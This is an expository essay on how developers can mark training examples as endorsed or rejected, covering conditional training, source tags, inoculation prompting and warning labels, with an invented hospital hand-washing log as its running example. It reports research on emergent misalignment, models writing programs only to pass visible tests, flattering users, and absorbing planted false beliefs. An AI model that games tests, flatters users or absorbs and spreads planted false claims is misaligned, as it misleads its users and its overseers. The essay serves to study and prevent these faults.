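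Suppose that reviewers accept 38 of the 40 washes in the invented log, and 6 of the 60 skips. One simple model assumes that

score of an action = ln(times accepted / times rejected).

Washing then scores ln(38/2) = 2.94 and skipping scores ln(6/54) = −2.20, so washing is ahead by 5.14. The Boltzmann formula, which used only how often staff washed, put skipping ahead by 0.41. Washing's lead of 5.14 would stay the same if staff skipped ten times as often and reviewers accepted the same share of the skips.

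Failures also contain information that successes lack. If no successful contact in the log involves a nurse who wore gloves instead of washing, a learner cannot tell from the successes alone whether gloves are a bad substitute or nobody tried them. Twenty failed contacts with gloves would be good evidence that they are a bad substitute.

A label on a whole sequence is harder to use. A shift labeled as a failure may contain 19 hand washes and one skip, and the learner has to work out which action was at fault. Reviewers who judge by results may also fail a nurse who washed properly but whose patient became infected anyway.

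Korbak and colleagues point out that conditional training closely resembles the decision transformer, a 2021 method for learning from demonstrations annotated with rewards. The decision transformer trains on sequences of rewards, situations and actions. In use, it receives a high reward as part of its input and produces the action that would normally go with it. The reward does the same job as the "good" token in conditional training.

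### Source tags

Sometimes nobody has judged the individual items, but the developer knows where each one came from. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn from experience which sources to rely on. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages:

1. The model learned definitions along with questions and answers. Each definition said that a made-up name, such as "xyz", stood for a famous person, such as Cleopatra. Definitions under one tag always agreed with the answers (for example, that xyz was a queen). Definitions under another tag never did.
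2. The model then learned new definitions under both tags, with no questions or answers about them.

Finally, the researchers asked questions about the new names. Both tags were random six-character strings, so the model could have learned only from the first stage that one was more reliable.

The model's answers fitted the new definitions more often when those definitions carried the reliable tag. The effect was small but statistically significant across 20 runs, and it disappeared when each tag had been right only half the time in the first stage. When the better tag had been right 95% of the time, the model relied on it so heavily that it absorbed that tag's false definitions more than the other tag's true ones. Similarly, if a court's opinions had proved reliable in earlier training, a model might absorb the few repugnant rules among them more readily than sound rules from a source that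 had proved unreliable.

When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly whom a new name stood for, it did better on definitions with a third tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. This result is hard to explain, and it means the experiment may be better evidence that models learn to discount a bad source than that they learn to favor a good one. The researchers used only artificial data and do not know for certain what causes the effect.

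Real source tags are easy to get for web text, because it usually comes with an address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the source website before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. Their model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten tests, and a standard model needed 50% more data to reach the same score.

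Naming a website in the prompt also affected the finished model's output. On a test of commonsense questions, the model got 60.9% right when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with 4chan's. When the prompt began with Wikipedia's address, the model produced toxic text several times less often than a standard model given no address. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, although they found that results varied little between runs.

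The addresses improved learning even when they were meaningless. When Gao and colleagues replaced each one with a random string, the model again scored 56.7%, so apparently the addresses helped only by marking which documents belonged together. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to invent status marks, but a document's source does not show whether the behavior it describes is endorsed. A hospital's address would appear on both its hygiene policy and its log of skipped washes.

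The unmarked last stage of training would need care if the marks showed whether items were endorsed, rejected or only observed. Gao and colleagues added this stage because a model trained only on text with addresses did badly when the addresses were missing, averaging 50.3%. If the stage mixed endorsed and rejected items, the model would again learn to produce both. A developer could avoid this by using only endorsed items there.

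### Inoculation prompting

Endorsed and rejected traits often occur in the same example, so a developer cannot separate them by sorting the data. For example, a program may solve a problem correctly but contain a security flaw. In October 2025, two groups published a way to train a model to learn the endorsed trait without the rejected one. The developer adds an instruction asking for the rejected trait to each training prompt, then removes the instruction when the model is in use.

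In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. With no added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English, often in capitals.

Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising. During training, a model changes more when it predicts the text badly. The usual measure of a bad prediction is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the text. Suppose the model gives a Spanish answer a 1% chance under an ordinary prompt and a 95% chance when told to speak Spanish. The measure is 4.61 with the ordinary prompt and 0.05 with the instruction, so the instruction leaves the model almost nothing to learn about Spanish. The capitals are still surprising, so the model learns them.

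Tan and colleagues used the method against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. They tested it on insecure code, answers that cheat on their assigned tasks, and odd tastes in the arts, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts substantially reduced the wider misbehavior in all three cases, but the models still learned the narrow habit. A similar-looking prompt that did not mention any fault did not reduce the wider misbehavior.

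Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), also in a paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried to reduce the faults themselves. They trained smaller models on four kinds of flawed data: programs written only to pass a visible test, restaurant reviews with a misleading pattern in their ratings, mathematics answers that always praised the user's solution, and toxic replies from an online forum. In each case, suitable instructions reduced the fault without much loss of the skill. Although every example in the programming task was a cheat, two of the four instructions for that task produced a model that wrote more correct programs than it had before training.

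Instructions that drew out the fault more strongly before training generally worked better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five comparisons. But small differences in wording mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery far more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". A developer must know about a fault to describe it. In two of six models, the training also increased obedience to requests for bad behavior. Wichers and colleagues saw early signs that the protection weakens with longer training.

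The model keeps what it learned under the instruction even after the instruction is removed. Tan and colleagues found that later prompts about writing code could still bring out the wider misbehavior. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts that shared keywords with the instruction, or even negated it, could do the same. It also cites a report that inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in a company's own reinforcement learning, not just in laboratory examples.

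Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model and remove later. They train one adapter on the unwanted trait alone, keep it attached with its weights frozen while a second adapter learns from the mixed data, and then discard the first. This works even for traits that no instruction can draw out. In one test, the training answers were in French written in a cipher that the model could not yet use. Models trained with this method learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed to prevent models from learning it.

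Across nine tests, the adapters suppressed unwanted traits well and created fewer accidental triggers than prompts. But the simplest version lost more of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting, and versions that kept more of it created more triggers. The margins of error are wide, so it is unclear how much better adapters are overall.

### Warnings written as ordinary prose

The most obvious way to mark a bad example is to say in the text that it is bad. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested this by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model on training sets that mixed insecure and clean code, then asking it for programs that could contain the same flaws.

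| Training text | Share of outputs with insecure code |
|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 16.7% |
| Insecure code without a warning | 83.3% |
| Insecure code marked "do not use" or similar | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references, as in fiction or news | 23.3% |
| Extra secure code only | 10.0% |

The warnings made no statistically significant difference. Enkhbayar does not state how many outputs each figure is based on, but all six are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests about 30 per condition. If so, the margin of error on the gap between marked and unmarked code is about 20 percentage points either way, and the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the warnings. The rise from 16.7% to 76.7% is much too large to be chance. The experiment covers only code and one small model, and larger models may handle warnings better.

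The model trained on marked code also included the warning in every output. It had therefore learned that warnings and insecure code appear together, but it had also learned to write both when asked for a program.

This result is compatible with an earlier finding that insecure code causes less emergent misalignment when the training examples present it as educational. Enkhbayar measured how often a model wrote insecure code, while the earlier work measured whether it also misbehaved on other subjects. Tan and colleagues explain the earlier finding as a form of inoculation, because the context gives an innocent reason for the flaws. Such context may limit how far misbehavior spreads to other subjects without stopping the model from writing insecure code.

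Signs of credibility in a text can be as ineffective as warnings. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 artificial documents supporting a false claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model adopted the claim just as firmly whether the documents attributed it to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had found that sources matter, but their training data repeatedly contradicted one source. Here all the documents agreed, so the model had no such evidence against any of them.

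Slocum and colleagues also tried a disclaimer after training, telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. Its acceptance of the false claims fell only slightly, although it held the most blatant ones, such as a wrong law of gravity, less firmly. A developer who finds that a model has learned a rejected norm probably cannot rely on a prompt to undo it.

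### What makes a mark work

Two conditions explain most of these results: the mark has to change what the model should predict, and somebody has to set it when the model is in use. The table applies these conditions to the invented log, assuming a model that exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training text. The 40 washes are marked "endorsed" and the 60 skips are marked "rejected".

| Training text | What the developer supplies in use | How often the model washes |
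|---|---|---|
| Actions without marks | Nothing | 40% |
| Correct mark before each action | "Endorsed" | 100% |
| Correct mark before each action | Nothing | 40% |
| Correct mark after each action | Nothing | 40% |
| Mark before each action, one in ten wrong | "Endorsed" | 86% |
| Random mark before each action | "Endorsed" | 40% |
| The same mark before every action | That mark | 40% |

In the third row, the training data is marked perfectly, but the model generates its own mark before it acts. It writes "endorsed" 40% of the time and "rejected" 60% of the time, then acts in line with the mark it wrote. Enkhbayar's model did much the same when it wrote a warning and then insecure code.

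A mark placed after an action can't guide a language model's choice of action, because the model writes from left to right and has already written the action when it reaches the mark. A developer could still have the model write several drafts and keep one that it marks "endorsed". An overruling also comes after the opinion it overrules, so a developer would have to copy the warning from a citator and put it before the opinion.

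If one mark in ten is wrong, 36 washes and 6 skips are marked "endorsed", so washes make up 36/42, or 86%, of the endorsed records. The wrong marks let in some of the conduct that marking was supposed to exclude.

Inoculation prompting is an apparent exception to the rule in the last row, because it often puts the same instruction before every example and still works. Real models have already learned from pretraining what an instruction like "You always speak in Spanish" means, so it changes their predictions before fine-tuning begins, while a meaningless tag would not.

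In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token for a "quarantine" setting and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AI systems may behave badly there but behave well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with the token in every prompt, and tested it without the token. The model gave bad advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had seen the token but not the documents. On tests of broader misbehavior, the rates were 17% and 41%. The token alone did not reduce misbehavior.

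A mark can get its meaning from contrast within the data, as "good" and "bad" tokens do, or from something the model learned earlier. The second approach is still unreliable. Ordinary inoculation prompting was better than the invented token at preventing risky advice, and the benefit did not transfer reliably to models with 30 billion or 550 billion parameters. Even without the token, prompts that resembled those used in training brought back some of the bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues do not consider the method ready for developers to rely on.

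### A record that keeps its status

A developer can only mark what somebody has recorded. The illustration below shows a five-field record format, filled in for one invented hand-washing entry.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Act | On March 14, 2025, a nurse began chest compressions without washing, because the patient's heart had stopped. |
| Who judged it | The hospital's infection-control officer, who called it a breach |
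| By what authority | The hospital's 2023 policy, which required washing before every contact |
| When | March 17, 2025 |
| Later status | Permitted since January 10, 2026, when the hospital added an exception for cardiac arrest |

The developer could turn this entry into two training examples. One would begin with "rejected under the 2023 policy" and the other with "endorsed under the 2026 policy", each followed by a description of the act. When using the model, the developer would ask for conduct endorsed under the current policy. Without the last field, the model would learn only that the nurse should have washed first.

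The first field has to include the circumstances, because nobody could later tell from "did not wash" alone that the new exception applied. The second and third fields keep the officer's verdict separate from the policy behind it, since the officer may have applied the rule without agreeing with it.

When nobody has judged an act, the middle three fields stay empty and the mark should be "only observed". Treating such entries as endorsed would mistake a lack of judgment for approval. The marks can still be useful when many entries are unjudged. Korbak and colleagues mention later work that got good results on toxicity with control tokens on only a fraction of the training data.

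Few existing records fill all five fields. The Dutch hand-rub dispensers counted uses, so their data fill only part of the first field. A normative label adds a verdict, but annotators rarely note which guideline led them to it. Court opinions usually cover the first four fields, so they are unusually good material. The later status is missing most often, because someone has to return to an old entry after the rule changes, and outside the law hardly anyone is paid to do that.
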